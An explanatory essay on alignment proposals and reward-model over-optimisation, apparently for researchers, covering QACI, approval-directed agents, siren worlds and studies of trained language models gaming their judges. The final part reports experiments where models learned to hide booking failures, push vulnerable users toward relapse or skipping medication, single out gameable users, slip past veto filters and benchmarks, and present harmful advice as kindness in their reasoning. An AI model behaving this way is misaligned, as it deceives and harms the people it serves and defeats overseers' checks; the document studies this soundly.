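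The AI that interprets the definition also has to be unusual, in that it cares only about the score of its one action. Leake says that designers must therefore contain it very securely, or it might take over the world to get more computing power for finding the answer. A reader commented that so many constraints would probably require a strongly superintelligent AI from the start, whereas a good plan would let people increase an AI's abilities gradually.

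### Which version of a wiser Alice?

Alice's chain of notes is meant to let her reflect for far longer than a week. *The QACI alignment plan*, an index of posts on the proposal, has a heading for QACI as an implementation of "long reflection / CEV". CEV, or coherent extrapolated volition, is Yudkowsky's proposal that an AI should act on what humanity would want after suitable reflection. A single person's extrapolated volition is roughly what she would want if she knew more, thought more clearly and were closer to the person she wished to be.

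This is also a question about what someone would have said, but the imagined change is much larger than a different month with a household assistant, and the procedure isn't specified. Alice might read every relevant fact in whatever order she liked, spend a trial year in each house she could move to, or have a hundred copies of herself debate the matter for a thousand years. These procedures may give different answers, and so may two versions of the same one. Even if she reads exactly the same material, she may keep the house if she starts with stories of families who regretted moving and reads everything else in that light, but sell it if she starts with twenty years of repair bills.

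A common view among philosophers who reject objective moral facts is that what is good for Alice is whatever an idealised Alice would want. On that view, the procedure for idealising Alice defines the right answer, so people can't test rival procedures against an independent answer, as they can test ways of measuring a building against its actual height.

Alice's own opinions about how to reflect could guide the choice of procedure, but she may be undecided about that too, or change her mind once she sees where a procedure leads. Asking the idealised Alice which procedure was best is circular. It would also rule out very little, because even a bad procedure could lead her to endorse it, just as people who have joined a cult often say that joining opened their eyes.

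A maximising agent can exploit disagreement between procedures. Suppose reading the family stories first leaves Alice with a reward function under which the agent can score 5, while reading the repair bills first leaves her with one under which it can score 9. An agent told to do what she would want "if she knew more" will interpret that phrase so that the repair bills come first. It could defend this interpretation quite well, since its idealised Alice has heard no lies and missed no facts.

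All reasonable procedures might converge on one answer, in which case the agent would gain nothing by choosing between them. Partial agreement would also help, because if every plausible procedure leaves Alice opposed to some plan, the designers can exclude that plan without deciding which procedure is best. But nobody has shown how far people's values would converge, and the agent has an incentive to exploit any remaining disagreement.

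To leave the agent no choice, the designers would have to settle at least these things before it starts:

- whom to idealise, and from what date
- what the person learns, in what order and with whose help
- whether they may alter their own mind, and how far
- when the reflection ends, and what happens if it produces no usable answer
- how to combine the results when several runs or several people disagree

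QACI settles some of these choices by fixing the person, the week and the opening question, and by using a set phrase at the start of an answer to mark it as final. Alice decides the order of study herself as she reflects. This takes the decision away from the agent, though her conclusions may depend on her mood that week or on what she had been reading. Such accidents are less dangerous than a choice the agent makes, because nobody selected them for the score they would produce.

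The rule for combining results can change which plan wins, even if the weights stay the same. Suppose the designers give 60% of the weight to the procedure that favours keeping the house and 40% to the one that favours selling. If they combine the raw scores from the earlier table, selling wins by 4.8 to 3.4. If they first rescale each reward function so that its better plan scores 1 and its worse plan 0, keeping the house wins by 0.6 to 0.4. An agent that could choose the rule would use the raw scores, because the winning plan would then score 4.8 instead of 0.6.

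## A fixed judge can still be fooled: approval-directed agents and learned reward models

Suppose the designers fix the person, the question and the circumstances of a consultation in advance. The agent can't change any of these, but it still chooses which plan to carry out based on the modelled human's ratings. If those ratings contain mistakes, a wide enough search will find plans that are rated higher than they should be.

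### An agent that asks only about its next action

Christiano describes a simple agent with a fixed judge in *Approval directed agents*, another of his Arbital posts. For each action it could take, the agent estimates how highly a person, whom Christiano calls the overseer, would rate that action after considering it at length. It then takes the action with the highest expected rating. The overseer seldom actually rates anything. In one version, the agent predicts how the overseer would rate an action from 0 to 1 if they understood the situation and had a few hours to decide.

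With Alice as the overseer, the agent maximises V(a, c₀). Like a current-RF agent, it gains nothing by making her more agreeable tomorrow. It also can't justify an unpleasant method by the information it would gain. *Abstract approval-direction*, a related post, borrows Yudkowsky's example of an AI that considers taking its user's brain apart to learn everything in it. To reject this plan, an approval-directed agent only has to predict that the user would object, which is easy. For the same reason, it wouldn't interrogate Alice all night about her house.

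The proposal is also easier to check, because a few hours at a desk is close to ordinary life and people can compare the agent's predictions with what a real overseer says. The overseer has less time to reach strange conclusions than the hypothetical person in the 2012 proposal, who reflects for centuries. Mistakes may also do less harm. If an apathetic overseer rates actions carelessly, Christiano expects a half-hearted agent whose faults people would soon notice, rather than one that pursues a distorted goal and hides it.

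The drawback is that the agent, like a MONA agent, is limited by what the overseer can recognise as good. But the overseer's deliberation is hypothetical, so the designers can easily improve it by supposing that she has powerful computers and many assistants, or that she examines each small step of the agent's reasoning.

The rating scale must be chosen carefully even when the overseer is honest and well informed. Christiano imagines an agent that thinks a bridge has a 1% chance of collapsing, and that the overseer knows whether it will. If the overseer rates the best action 1 and every other action 0, driving across has an expected rating of 0.99 and turning back 0.01, so the agent drives. If the overseer instead gives 0 to driving onto a bridge that collapses but 0.995 to turning back from a sound one, turning back has the higher expected rating, about 0.995, so the agent turns back.

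None of this prevents the action itself from influencing the judge, because Alice has to consider an action before she can rate it. Suppose one possible action is to send her brother a forty-page letter about the housing market. The modelled Alice reads the letter to decide whether the agent should send it, and by the last page she may think that selling is wise and that her brother ought to hear why, even though the question was plain and nobody altered her memory. The agent picks the letter she rates highest out of all the letters it could write, and that may be the most persuasive one rather than the most accurate.

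Christiano recognises that an overseer may overrate some actions because she doesn't understand them, and that an agent that maximises her approval might find those actions. He proposes making the agent's internal decisions depend on approval too. Alice wouldn't approve of searching for letters that fool her, so the agent wouldn't start the search. At some level, though, a program has to carry out its next instruction without an approval check. Christiano thinks the most important question for further research is probably whether anyone can build an intelligent agent of this kind without introducing goal-directed behaviour inside it.

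### Siren worlds and marketing worlds

Armstrong imagines an evil AI that can only design possible future worlds and submit them for people to inspect. If they approve of a world, it becomes real. The AI has to present each world honestly, so it can influence people only through the design. It would design what Armstrong calls a siren world, one that looks irresistible on inspection but conceals terrible suffering. It could hide the suffering because a future is vast and inspectors can look at only a little of it. The world could also be designed to seem forbidding at first, then reward the inspectors' curiosity with what feel like deeper and deeper insights into their own values, until they trust it completely.

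If a siren world is possible, an unrestricted search would consider it even with no evil AI and nobody who means harm. Armstrong had in mind searches like the one in Christiano's 2012 proposal.

Siren worlds may be rare, since they need both the suffering and the means of concealing it. A marketing world is one that impresses the inspectors as much as possible. It needn't conceal anything, and it may be good or bad in every other way. Armstrong imagines two superintelligences competing for a high score on a scale they both know. One looks after independent, happy people without compelling them to do anything, while the other controls a population of puppets. The puppets will probably score higher, because they can do whatever the scale rewards, while happy people don't spend their days proving to a possible observer that they are happy.

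### How a search selects errors

Persuasion is only one source of error in a judge's ratings, and choosing the highest-rated plan favours overrated plans whatever the source. Suppose an agent considers 1,000 plans whose true values are drawn from a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The judge's rating of each plan is its true value plus an independent error from the same distribution, so the ratings have a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.41. The highest of 1,000 draws from a normal distribution is on average 3.24 standard deviations above the mean, so the top-rated plan scores about 3.24 × 1.41 = 4.6. Value and error contribute equally to the spread of the ratings, so on average half of that score is error, and the plan's true value is about 2.3.

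The agent overestimates its plan but hasn't chosen badly. A random plan would be worth 0 on average, and the best of the 1,000 would be worth about 3.2. A wider search would still help, since the top-rated of a million plans would be worth about 3.4.

Rare large errors make things worse. Suppose that one plan in 1,000 contains something like the forty-page letter, which makes the judge rate it 10 whatever its merits, and that such plans are worth 0 on average. The expected results are:

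| Plans considered | Score, ordinary errors only | True value, ordinary errors only | Score, with rare large errors | True value, with rare large errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.2 | 1.1 | 2.3 | 1.1 |
| 100 | 3.5 | 1.8 | 4.2 | 1.6 |
| 1,000 | 4.6 | 2.3 | 8.0 | 0.8 |
| 10,000 | 5.4 | 2.7 | 10.0 | 0.0 |

With the rare errors, the true value of the chosen plan peaks when the agent considers a little over 100 plans, then falls toward zero while the score keeps climbing. The judge is badly wrong about only one plan in 1,000, but that is enough to make it useless to an agent that considers 10,000. If the overrated plans were harmful instead of worthless, the agent would do worse than by choosing at random.

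Armstrong's remedy is to search fewer worlds. A thousand random worlds would probably include no siren or marketing worlds, but probably no good ones either, and finding a good one might require searching a trillion. He therefore suggests searching only realistic worlds. For example, 25 yes-or-no decisions about humanity's future lead to 2²⁵ worlds, or about 33 million. A marketing world is unlikely among so few, and some should be acceptable because the decisions are important. This fails if one of the decisions is whether to switch on an AI that is trying to impress the inspectors.

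He also considers satisficing, which means accepting any plan that is good enough instead of looking for the best. One commenter objected that an AI with slightly wrong values might create a world that looks good but isn't. There are more ways to get an AI's values slightly wrong than exactly right, so such worlds could be common among the worlds that pass inspection.

A related method, quantilising, chooses at random from the top-rated fraction of plans. In the example with rare large errors, an agent that chose from the top 1% would pick an overrated plan one time in ten. Its choices would be worth about 1.7 on average, however many plans it considered. But if it chose from the top 0.1%, almost all the candidates would be overrated and the average would be close to 0. The designers therefore need a rough idea of how common the judge's worst errors are to set the threshold.

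### Turner's case against optimising a judge's ratings

In 2022 the alignment researcher Alex Turner argued that people shouldn't build AIs in which one part proposes plans, another part judges them, and the first part's only goal is a high evaluation from the judge.

His main illustration is a mother whose son misbehaves at school. She could raise a child who cares about working hard and behaving well, or one who cares about doing whatever she would evaluate as working hard and behaving well. At first the two children would act alike. But suppose she has a crush on the gym teacher, so she slightly overrates any plan that keeps her son near him. The child who cares about her evaluations would start to put less effort into work and more into being near the teacher. If he became superintelligent, he might discover that an odd pattern of scribbles on a blackboard made his model of her return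 a rating of ten million. The other child would have no interest in the scribbles, since drawing them isn't hard work.

Turner doubts that a better judge would solve this. He considers a panel of enhanced humans who think for 5,000 years about how many diamonds a plan would produce. The number of possible plans grows exponentially with their length, and people's minds aren't secure, so he expects that some plan would impair the whole panel and make it return a huge number. He also argues that the difficulty doesn't come from the complexity of human values, since he can't think of a judge that would withstand a superintelligent search even for a goal as simple as planting flowers. This suggests to him that the design is at fault. He compares building a system in which one part tries to fool another to building a toaster with a small refrigerator inside it.

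The agent in this argument looks for plans that its judge overrates, without tampering with its reward. It can do this even if the judge is a mathematical function that exists nowhere in the world, like Christiano's hypothetical human. The argument also concerns what the finished agent wants, not how developers train it. Turner doesn't object to using a judge during training to produce an agent that cares about diamonds.

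One critic asked how developers would get the right values into such an agent. They would have to reward it when it seemed to be making diamonds, and they might sometimes reward it for pictures of diamonds they mistook for real ones. The agent could then come to value pictures, and would pursue them as single-mindedly as the other agent pursues ratings. The critic also thought a judge need not be perfect, as long as the agent it faces can't find and exploit its errors.

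A defender of Turner's position answered that developers who rely on a judge have to make the agent care about the judge's ratings and also need a judge that no plan the agent can devise will fool. With an agent that cares about diamonds, they only have to get the goal right. The agent will then use its own intelligence to avoid mistaking something else for a diamond, because a mistake would leave it with fewer diamonds.

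The critic accepted this description but disagreed that such an agent is the better choice. In the critic's view, both designs have the same underlying problem, that people can't accurately evaluate what an AI is doing, and solving it would make either design workable. The two eventually agreed that neither design was obviously better, though they still leaned in opposite directions. The critic preferred a judge partly because people don't yet know what they want an AI to value. An undecided judge can give the highest rating to a plan that leaves her time to think, whereas developers who instil values directly have to know which ones to reward. This is a strong argument for consulting a modelled human, since designers do so because they can't write the values down.

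Another reply is that a realistic agent compares two or three plans, not all possible ones. Turner agrees that this makes the danger much smaller. Someone who is grumpy while considering one of three research projects may reject the best one, but that mistake won't be a disaster. However, a short list is safe only if the process that produced it wasn't already selecting for high ratings. A system trained on past approval might propose three persuasive letters to Alice's brother because persuasive letters won approval before.

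Other AI systems might also help the judge. Christiano suggests that the agent could advise its overseer or help to define a better one, so that the two improve together. On this view, the overseer only has to stay slightly more capable than the agent. Turner replies that judging a plan is easier than making one only if the planner isn't designing the plan to get past the judge. Assistants that read the same plan make the search harder, but it can still select plans that fool them too.

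The assistants would be more useful if they could tell Alice why the agent had chosen a plan. If she learned that the agent had picked a letter for its effect on her, she could reject the letter without finding the flaw in its argument. The critic and the defender both thought that reading an AI's reasoning this way was promising. But it requires reliably finding out what the AI knows, which is the problem ARC set out to solve.

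### Learned reward models

Training a language model on predicted human ratings involves the same kind of search. Developers collect people's judgements about which of two answers is better and use them to train a reward model, a neural network that predicts such judgements. They then train the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. A reward model is much cruder than a modelled Alice, since it represents only a person's ratings. But developers usually keep this model of human judgement fixed while they train against it.

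Freezing the reward model stops the language model from editing its judge, but it doesn't keep the judge accurate. As *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) explains, training changes which answers the language model gives, and therefore where the reward model has to extrapolate. A reward model that was accurate about the original answers may be wrong about the ones that training favours.

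In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured how optimizing for a learned reward model's scores affects the quality of answers. Human ratings would have cost too much, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters, which they called the gold standard, in place of people. It compared 100,000 pairs of answers, and they used 90,000 of these comparisons to train smaller "proxy" reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then selected answers that scored well on a proxy, or trained a model to produce such answers, and checked the results against the gold standard.

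They did this in two ways. In best-of-n sampling, a language model writes n answers and the proxy picks the one it rates highest. In reinforcement learning, the proxy's scores change the language model itself. They measured how far each method had departed from the original model using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. This is the average, over the new answers, of the logarithm of how many times more likely each answer has become. For best-of-n sampling it equals log n − (n − 1)/n, which is about 5.9 for 1,000 answers and 10 for 60,000.

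Writing *d* for the square root of the divergence, they found that the gold-standard score followed these curves:

best-of-n sampling: R(d) = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d)

The constant α reflects how quickly quality improves at first, and β how strongly over-optimisation then lowers it. Quality peaks where the slope is zero, which is at d = α/(2β) for best-of-n sampling and d = e^(α/β − 1) for reinforcement learning. For example, if α were 1 and β were 0.25, best-of-n sampling would peak at d = 2, which takes about 150 answers. Quality would be back where it started at d = 4, after about 24 million answers, even though the proxy's score would have risen throughout. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using results for up to 1,000 answers, and its predictions then held for up to 60,000.

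Their results also say something about the errors. If the proxy's score were the true score plus independent, normally distributed noise, the expected true score would be

average + (score − average) × (variance of true scores) / (variance of true scores + variance of noise)

With equal variances, the formula gives the halving in the earlier example, from 4.6 to 2.3. It also implies that a higher proxy score always means a higher true score on average, so quality could never fall. Gao and colleagues saw it fall, and concluded that the noise must have a different distribution or that something else was also going wrong. Rare large errors, as in the right-hand columns of the earlier table, would produce such a fall.

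Larger proxies and more data led to better results, though proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance. A language model with 6 billion parameters didn't over-optimise more than one with 1.2 billion, and quality peaked at almost the same divergence for both. That is mildly reassuring for anyone who expects a more capable system to find more errors. But both were GPT-3 models, far weaker than today's, and neither was reasoning about how to fool its judge.

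### More recent measurements

Some training methods skip the reward model and adjust the language model directly to fit people's comparisons. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that quality rises and then falls with these methods too, and that Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning fits the results well. Correcting for answer length didn't prevent the fall and may have made it worse. So a system can over-optimise an imperfect record of human judgements even without a separate judge.

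How much searching a judge can withstand depends on how much data went into it. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, work out the relation for a simplified case, in which the true scores of possible answers are independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. With M comparisons and a limit of K on the KL divergence, they prove that no method can improve the average true score by more than

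σ √(2 min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

where p is the fraction of all answers that are relevant to a given prompt. They also show that a suitable method comes within a constant factor of this limit. To test the formula, they used a gold-standard reward model with 70 billion parameters, proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion, and up to 300,000 comparisons. It accounted for 97% to 99% of the variation in the results.

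The best value of K is therefore about log(pM). Below that, developers give up improvements that their data would support, and above it they risk over-optimisation. In best-of-n sampling the divergence grows with log n, so with ten times as many comparisons, developers can justify considering about ten times as many answers. But going from a thousand relevant comparisons to a million only doubles the logarithm, which raises the achievable improvement by a factor of about 1.4. If judgements by a modelled Alice behaved similarly, interviewing the real Alice for longer would not make a very wide search much safer.

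Quality doesn't always rise and then fall. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives the example of a judge that adds the same constant to every score. Its scores are wrong, but it ranks every answer correctly, so searching cannot exploit the error. The paper also cites Khalaf and colleagues (2025), who found conditions under which quality improves steadily, declines from the start, or declines and then recovers. The outcome depends on whether the judge's errors favour the answers that a search would pick.

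They often do, because imitating the signs of quality is usually easier than achieving it. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* describes a case in which rewriting a system's prompt raised a measure called rationale alignment from 23.1% to 80.0%, but only because the system imitated the expected vocabulary. It was no better at identifying defects. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a reward model that had accidentally learned to give high scores to answers containing apologies. The language model learned to exploit this, apologising persistently until training collapsed.

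*Better Call Reward* (2026) followed the process in a model trained to reason about law. The paper checked accuracy on 84 held-out examples early in training, and also calculated a "Confidence Theater Score" for how lawyerly the answers looked:

| Training step | Proxy reward | Accuracy | Confidence Theater Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | −0.350 | 0.500 | 0.890 |
| 30 | −0.342 | 0.440 | 0.916 |
| 45 | −0.088 | 0.333 | 0.937 |

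By the end of training, the model's accuracy on a larger set of 320 examples had fallen by 43 percentage points. It got 141 examples wrong that it had answered correctly before training, and only 4 right that it had previously got wrong. Its answers had also become longer, with more citations and legal jargon. This is a small study of one model, but it measured quality by correct answers, whereas most of the experiments above used another AI model as the standard.

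That choice of standard limits what those experiments can show. A gold-standard reward model makes errors, and so does GPT-4, which the 2024 study used to measure quality. If the proxy and the standard share a weakness, such as overrating confident prose, a search can exploit it without lowering the measured quality. Farquhar and colleagues could detect that tone swayed their frozen model only because they had built the loan data and knew the right answers, and nobody has a list of right answers about what Alice should value.

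### Countermeasures

The most common precaution is to penalise a language model during training for departing from its original behaviour. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives an example with three possible answers. Two have a probability of 0.49 each and true acceptabilities of 0.9 and 0.6. The third has a probability of 0.02 and an acceptability of 0.4, but a flaw in the reward model gives it the highest reward. Training with a penalty of strength λ multiplies each answer's original probability by e^(reward/λ), then rescales the results to add up to 1. If the bad answer's reward were 0.1 higher than the best answer's, the bad answer would become the more probable of the two once λ fell below about 0.03. A stronger penalty keeps the bad answer rare, but also limits how much more often the model gives the best answer.

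In Gao and colleagues' experiments, the penalty had the same effect on quality as stopping training early. It didn't raise the model's true score at any given divergence, though they warn that this result may depend on their set-up. Choosing when to stop is also difficult without a trustworthy measure of quality. In the legal study, accuracy had dropped from 0.500 to 0.333 when the logged divergence was only about 0.007. That figure may not be comparable with Gao and colleagues' numbers, but it suggests that a small departure in the wrong direction can do a lot of damage.

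Another approach is to use several judges. Suppose an agent considers 1,000 plans with ordinary errors, as before, but averages the ratings of five judges whose errors are independent. The true value of the top-rated plan rises from 2.3 to about 3.0. Averaging also helps with rare large errors if each plan fools only one judge. A worthless plan that gets 10 from one judge and 0 from the other four averages 2, whereas the best honest plan averages about 3.5. A more pessimistic agent could use the lowest of the five ratings, which would be 0 for the worthless plan. Aouad and colleagues cite earlier studies in which ensembles and pessimistic adjustments like these reduced over-optimisation. But if all five judges learned from the same people or data, some plans will fool all of them. For example, five copies of a modelled Alice would be no better than one at resisting a letter that exploits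 something in her character.

The designers can also retrain the judge on the answers that fooled it. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) reports that Wolf and colleagues slowed over-optimisation by repeatedly retraining with new human feedback, though each round helped less than the last. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* uses the language model's internal states to update the reward model throughout training, so that the language model has no fixed pattern to exploit.

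Retraining gives up part of what freezing achieved, because an agent that plans ahead may try to influence the next version of the judge, as Hibbard's agent might before a refresh. The new ratings must also come from someone the agent's plans haven't persuaded. If the modelled Alice overrates the forty-page letter, the designers can show it to the real Alice and correct the model with her answer. That works if she sees through the letter, but if it persuades her too, the retrained model will rate it just as highly, with her apparent endorsement.

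## Training language models on simulated users: the manipulation experiments

An AI has more ways to raise its score with a simulated person than with a reward model that only scores answers, because the person can also reply, hesitate and act on bad advice. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2025) trained language models to please simulated people and recorded how the models learned to treat them.

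The experiments imitate the commercial practice of training chatbots on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Companies get these ratings for free, and training on them could make a chatbot more popular and more personal. But a chatbot can also get a thumbs-up by lying to its user or encouraging something the user will regret.

### Four kinds of conversation

The researchers used another language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, to write about 128,000 opening situations in four settings:

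| Setting | What the simulated user brings | Turns | How harmful behaviour can raise the rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Therapy | A problem such as gambling, anger or smoking, and a wish to give in to it | 1 | The AI encourages the user to give in |
| Booking | A request for a flight, hotel, restaurant or event, which the booking software fails to complete | 2 | The AI hides the failure |
| Advice | Doubts about doing something risky, such as skipping medication | 2 | The AI talks the user into it, and the user enjoys it |
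| Politics | A question that reveals the user's ideology | 1 | The AI agrees, however extreme the view |

In the booking setting, the AI sees an error message that the user can't see. In the advice setting, a separate model estimates from the conversation how likely the user is to go ahead with the action they asked about. A user who goes ahead returns to report a good experience and tends to rate the AI's next reply more highly. For example, a transplant patient asks whether it is safe to skip one day of their anti-rejection drugs. The trained AI suggests taking a break, and the patient skips the dose. When the patient comes back feeling wonderful, the AI congratulates them.

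### How the simulated users gave feedback

Each simulated user was a language model with a set of instructions. Williams and colleagues used Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model from Meta with 8 billion parameters, for three of the settings. They found its ratings too unrealistic in the advice setting, so they used OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini there. The simulator rated each reply from 1 to 10 as the user would, and they averaged the ten possible ratings, weighting each by the probability the simulator gave it.

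Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) included their instructions to the user simulator in an earlier version of the paper. In the therapy conversations about overspending, they told the simulator that the user would like the chatbot to affirm the decision to overspend. In the booking conversations, they told it that the user doesn't like errors. The researchers therefore specified the weakness that the AI later exploited.

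They trained the AI by repeating four steps:

1. The AI holds a conversation from each of a batch of openings, usually 160 per environment.
2. The simulated user rates the AI's replies.
3. The best-rated sixteenth of the conversations count as thumbs-up and the worst-rated sixteenth as thumbs-down.
4. Training makes replies like the first group more likely and replies like the second group less likely.

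The fourth step used Kahneman–Tversky Optimization (KTO), which learns from separate good and bad examples and doesn't need two answers to the same question. Training continued until the ratings levelled off, and the researchers then tested the version with the highest rating, as a company probably would. They never asked the AI to manipulate anyone. It found new behaviour only through random variation in its own replies.

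### What the models learned

The main experiments started from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which already had safety training. The simulated users' average ratings rose in every setting:

| Setting | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy | 4.30 | 8.61 |
| Booking | 2.91 | 8.28 |
| Advice | 8.35 | 9.50 |
| Politics | 6.76 | 9.62 |

To measure harm, Williams and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini score the conversations from 1 to 10 for faults such as harmfulness or lying. They rescaled the scores from 0 to 1 and counted the conversations above 0.5. For the advice setting, they counted how often the simulated user took the harmful action. By these measures, the original model almost always behaved well, apart from some of its advice. Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training in all four settings and grew more extreme.

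In the therapy setting, a pharmacist with a gambling addiction considered selling medication from work to pay for lottery tickets. The trained AI told her this was only borrowing against her future winnings and advised her on how to keep anyone from noticing. In the booking setting, the AI often said it had made the reservation. At other times it questioned whether the user really wanted to go, or asked for more details as though nothing had gone wrong.

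The size of the rise in ratings is a poor guide to the harm. Ratings rose least in the advice setting, by 1.15 points, yet the trained AI greatly increased how often users took the risky action. Harmful behaviour also carried over between settings. The model trained only on advice started to lie about bookings too, which raised its score in the booking setting from 2.91 before training to 7.68.

### Picking out the users who can be exploited

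In the runs described so far, every simulated user rewarded the harmful behaviour. Williams and colleagues thought this unrealistic for therapy, since many people would rate a difficult truth above encouragement to relapse. They therefore created two groups of therapy users. "Gameable" users rated the AI highly when it endorsed what they were tempted to do, and the others rated it highly when it advised against it.

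Each conversation opened with notes about the user, as if from the chatbot's memory of earlier sessions. The notes on gameable users mentioned traits such as relying too heavily on the chatbot's advice, while those on other users described independent people.

The AI learned to treat gameable users differently from the others even when only 2% of users were gameable, the smallest share for which the researchers report the effect. They tested this model on two versions of a restaurant owner named Mateo, who had shouted at his staff and snapped at his wife. The versions differed only in his listed character traits. The AI praised the independent Mateo for facing his anger and offered to explore its causes. It told the gameable Mateo that his family and staff were weak and that he should yell at them more.

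The average ratings show both halves of this strategy:

| AI | Rating by gameable users | Rating by other users |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 4.30 | 6.79 |
| Trained on gameable users only | 8.61 | 1.42 |
| Trained with 2% gameable users | 6.50 | 7.14 |

An AI that encouraged everybody's worst impulses would do very badly in a population with 2% gameable users. Using the ratings in the second row, its average would be 0.02 × 8.61 + 0.98 × 1.42, or about 1.56, compared with 6.74 for the untrained model. The AI that tells the groups apart averages 7.13, so a company watching the average would see a slightly better chatbot. Only about 0.04 points of that improvement come from the gameable users, and the rest comes from serving the others better.

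The strategy depends on the AI being able to tell gameable users from the others. If it had to treat everyone alike, harmful encouragement would gain 4.31 points with each gameable user and lose 5.37 with each of the others, so it would produce a net gain only if more than about 55% of users were gameable.

The AI easily learned to recognise gameable users. In follow-up experiments where half the users were gameable, the researchers removed any mention of gullibility and made favourite colour the only systematic difference between the two groups. The AI learned to exploit people who liked red, and did so faster than when gullibility was mentioned. Williams and colleagues suggest that calling a user gullible may have made the model more careful at first. When the opening messages offered few clues or none, the AI could still use what a user said in a second turn to tell the groups apart, though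 it made more mistakes. In those versions, it behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with gameable users and 20% of those with other users.

### Attempted remedies

Williams and colleagues first mixed ordinary safety examples into each round of training. This reduced the harmful behaviour only a little, even when safety examples made up 75% of the data.

The researchers then let GPT-4o-mini veto training conversations, reasoning that an outside model should easily see that a therapist mustn't recommend heroin. They tried four versions. One asked whether the AI's behaviour was harmful, and another supplied a long list of principles. A third graded harm from 1 to 5 and rejected anything above 2. The fourth used the rejected conversations as examples of what not to do. Vetoes often reduced the harm, but no version was clearly best and none solved the problem.

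In the booking setting, the veto stopped the AI from lying about reservations, but the AI learned a subtler way to hide booking failures. In one example, a user wanted a weekend pass to a film festival but wondered whether the subtitles might be tiring, and the booking software failed. The AI trained without a veto invented ticket details, while the AI trained with one agreed that reading subtitles for several films can be tiring and suggested trying a shorter film or a trailer first. The user never learned about the error and so had no reason to complain. This happened even though the veto model could see the error message and its instructions listed hiding errors from the user as an example of deception.

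The vetoes failed for two reasons. In the booking and advice settings, GPT-4o-mini missed much of the subtle steering, so those conversations stayed in the training data. In therapy and politics, it removed most of the seriously harmful conversations, but the remaining borderline ones were enough to teach the AI harmful behaviour, presumably because the users still preferred the most encouraging of them. Filtering out every plainly bad example can therefore leave the incentive to manipulate in place.

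In *Targeted Manipulation & Deception*, a talk about the work, Carroll compared this to whack-a-mole. Developers who detect and remove one form of manipulation may get a subtler one, since the AI still gains by manipulating. An audience member asked whether a model could identify gameable users so that developers could leave them out of training. Carroll thought the idea might have merit, because the trained AI's written reasoning sometimes named the traits that made a user vulnerable. Leaving those users out could help with therapy, where only some users reward harmful replies, but not with bookings, where nobody can see the error message and the AI can deceive anyone.

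### What the standard tests missed

Williams and colleagues also ran the trained models through published tests. One measures how far a model's accuracy on quiz questions shifts when the user suggests an answer. Another measures how much its feedback on a piece of work changes when the user claims to like it, dislike it or have written it. The third measures how often a model produces at least one toxic continuation in 25 attempts at finishing a sentence. Lower scores are better on all three:

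| Model | Sycophancy in answers | Sycophancy in feedback | Toxicity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.14 | 0.31 | 0.12 |
| Therapy, all users gameable | 0.21 | 0.31 | 0.18 |
| Therapy, 2% of users gameable | 0.13 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| Therapy, with safety examples mixed in | 0.06 | 0.24 | 0.04 |
| Booking | 0.14 | 0.31 | 0.12 |
| Politics | 0.23 | 0.29 | 0.15 |
| Advice | 0.11 | 0.21 | 0.10 |

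The model that had learned to single out vulnerable people looked no worse in the tests than the original model. The one trained with extra safety examples looked much better, although it still encouraged therapy users to harm themselves. Nothing in the tests suggests that the user is vulnerable, so they don't trigger the behaviour. Someone would have to examine conversations like those in training to find it, which usually only the developer can do.

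Reading the model's reasoning exposed its manipulation only some of the time. The researchers told a model trained with 10% gameable users to write out its motives before answering, which it had never done in training. With a gameable user addicted to methamphetamine, it wrote that the man depended on its guidance and that it planned to avoid mentioning the drug's harms. That would alert anyone who read it. More often, though, the model wrote that the harmful advice was good for the user. In one extreme case, according to the notes, thousands of doctors were certain the drug would kill the user. The model advised against taking it in only one of 20 attempts, and in a typical response it wrote that the doctors were wrong.

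Williams and colleagues call this motivated reasoning induced by reinforcement learning. They warn that a model's written reasoning may not reflect how it reaches its answers, and they needed a very insistent prompt to get more than vague explanations. Still, a monitor looking for an open admission of manipulation would miss many of these cases, because the model's reasoning presents the advice as kindness.

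### How this resembles consulting a modelled human

As with the modelled Alice, the AI's score is the opinion of a simulated person. In the notation of the opening section, the AI's reply is the plan, *a*, but it also affects the consultation, *c*, because the simulated person reads the reply before rating it. The simulator's parameters never change, but the AI can change the text the simulator works from, which contains everything the simulated person has heard, decided and experienced.

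The AI changes the user more in some settings than in others. The advice conversations are closest to an AI that manipulates the person it consults. The AI turns a hesitant user into one who has done something risky and is pleased about it, and the changed user then rates the AI. In the booking conversations, the AI misinforms the user but does not otherwise change them, which is input tampering. The therapy and politics conversations last a single turn, and the AI learns what the user rewards and supplies it.

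Williams and colleagues call the AI's behaviour "feedback gaming" rather than "tampering", which they think suggests deeper and more lasting changes to a person's values. They see the AI as exploiting a fault in how users reward it, though they accept that the mathematics could describe it either way. The choice of word seems less clear-cut in the advice setting, where the AI does alter the person who later gives the rating.

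These experiments differ in three important ways from the case of an AI that consults its own world model. First, the simulated user is part of the training set-up, so the AI can influence it only by talking and can't edit its character, as an agent might edit its model of Alice. Second, the AI can't rehearse. An agent with its own model of Alice could privately try ten thousand wordings before using one, whereas the AI in these experiments had to learn from ratings over many rounds of training. Third, the modelled Alice is supposed to judge whether a plan is good, while the simulated users rate how satisfied they are with a reply, which is a worse guide to a person's interests even without manipulation.

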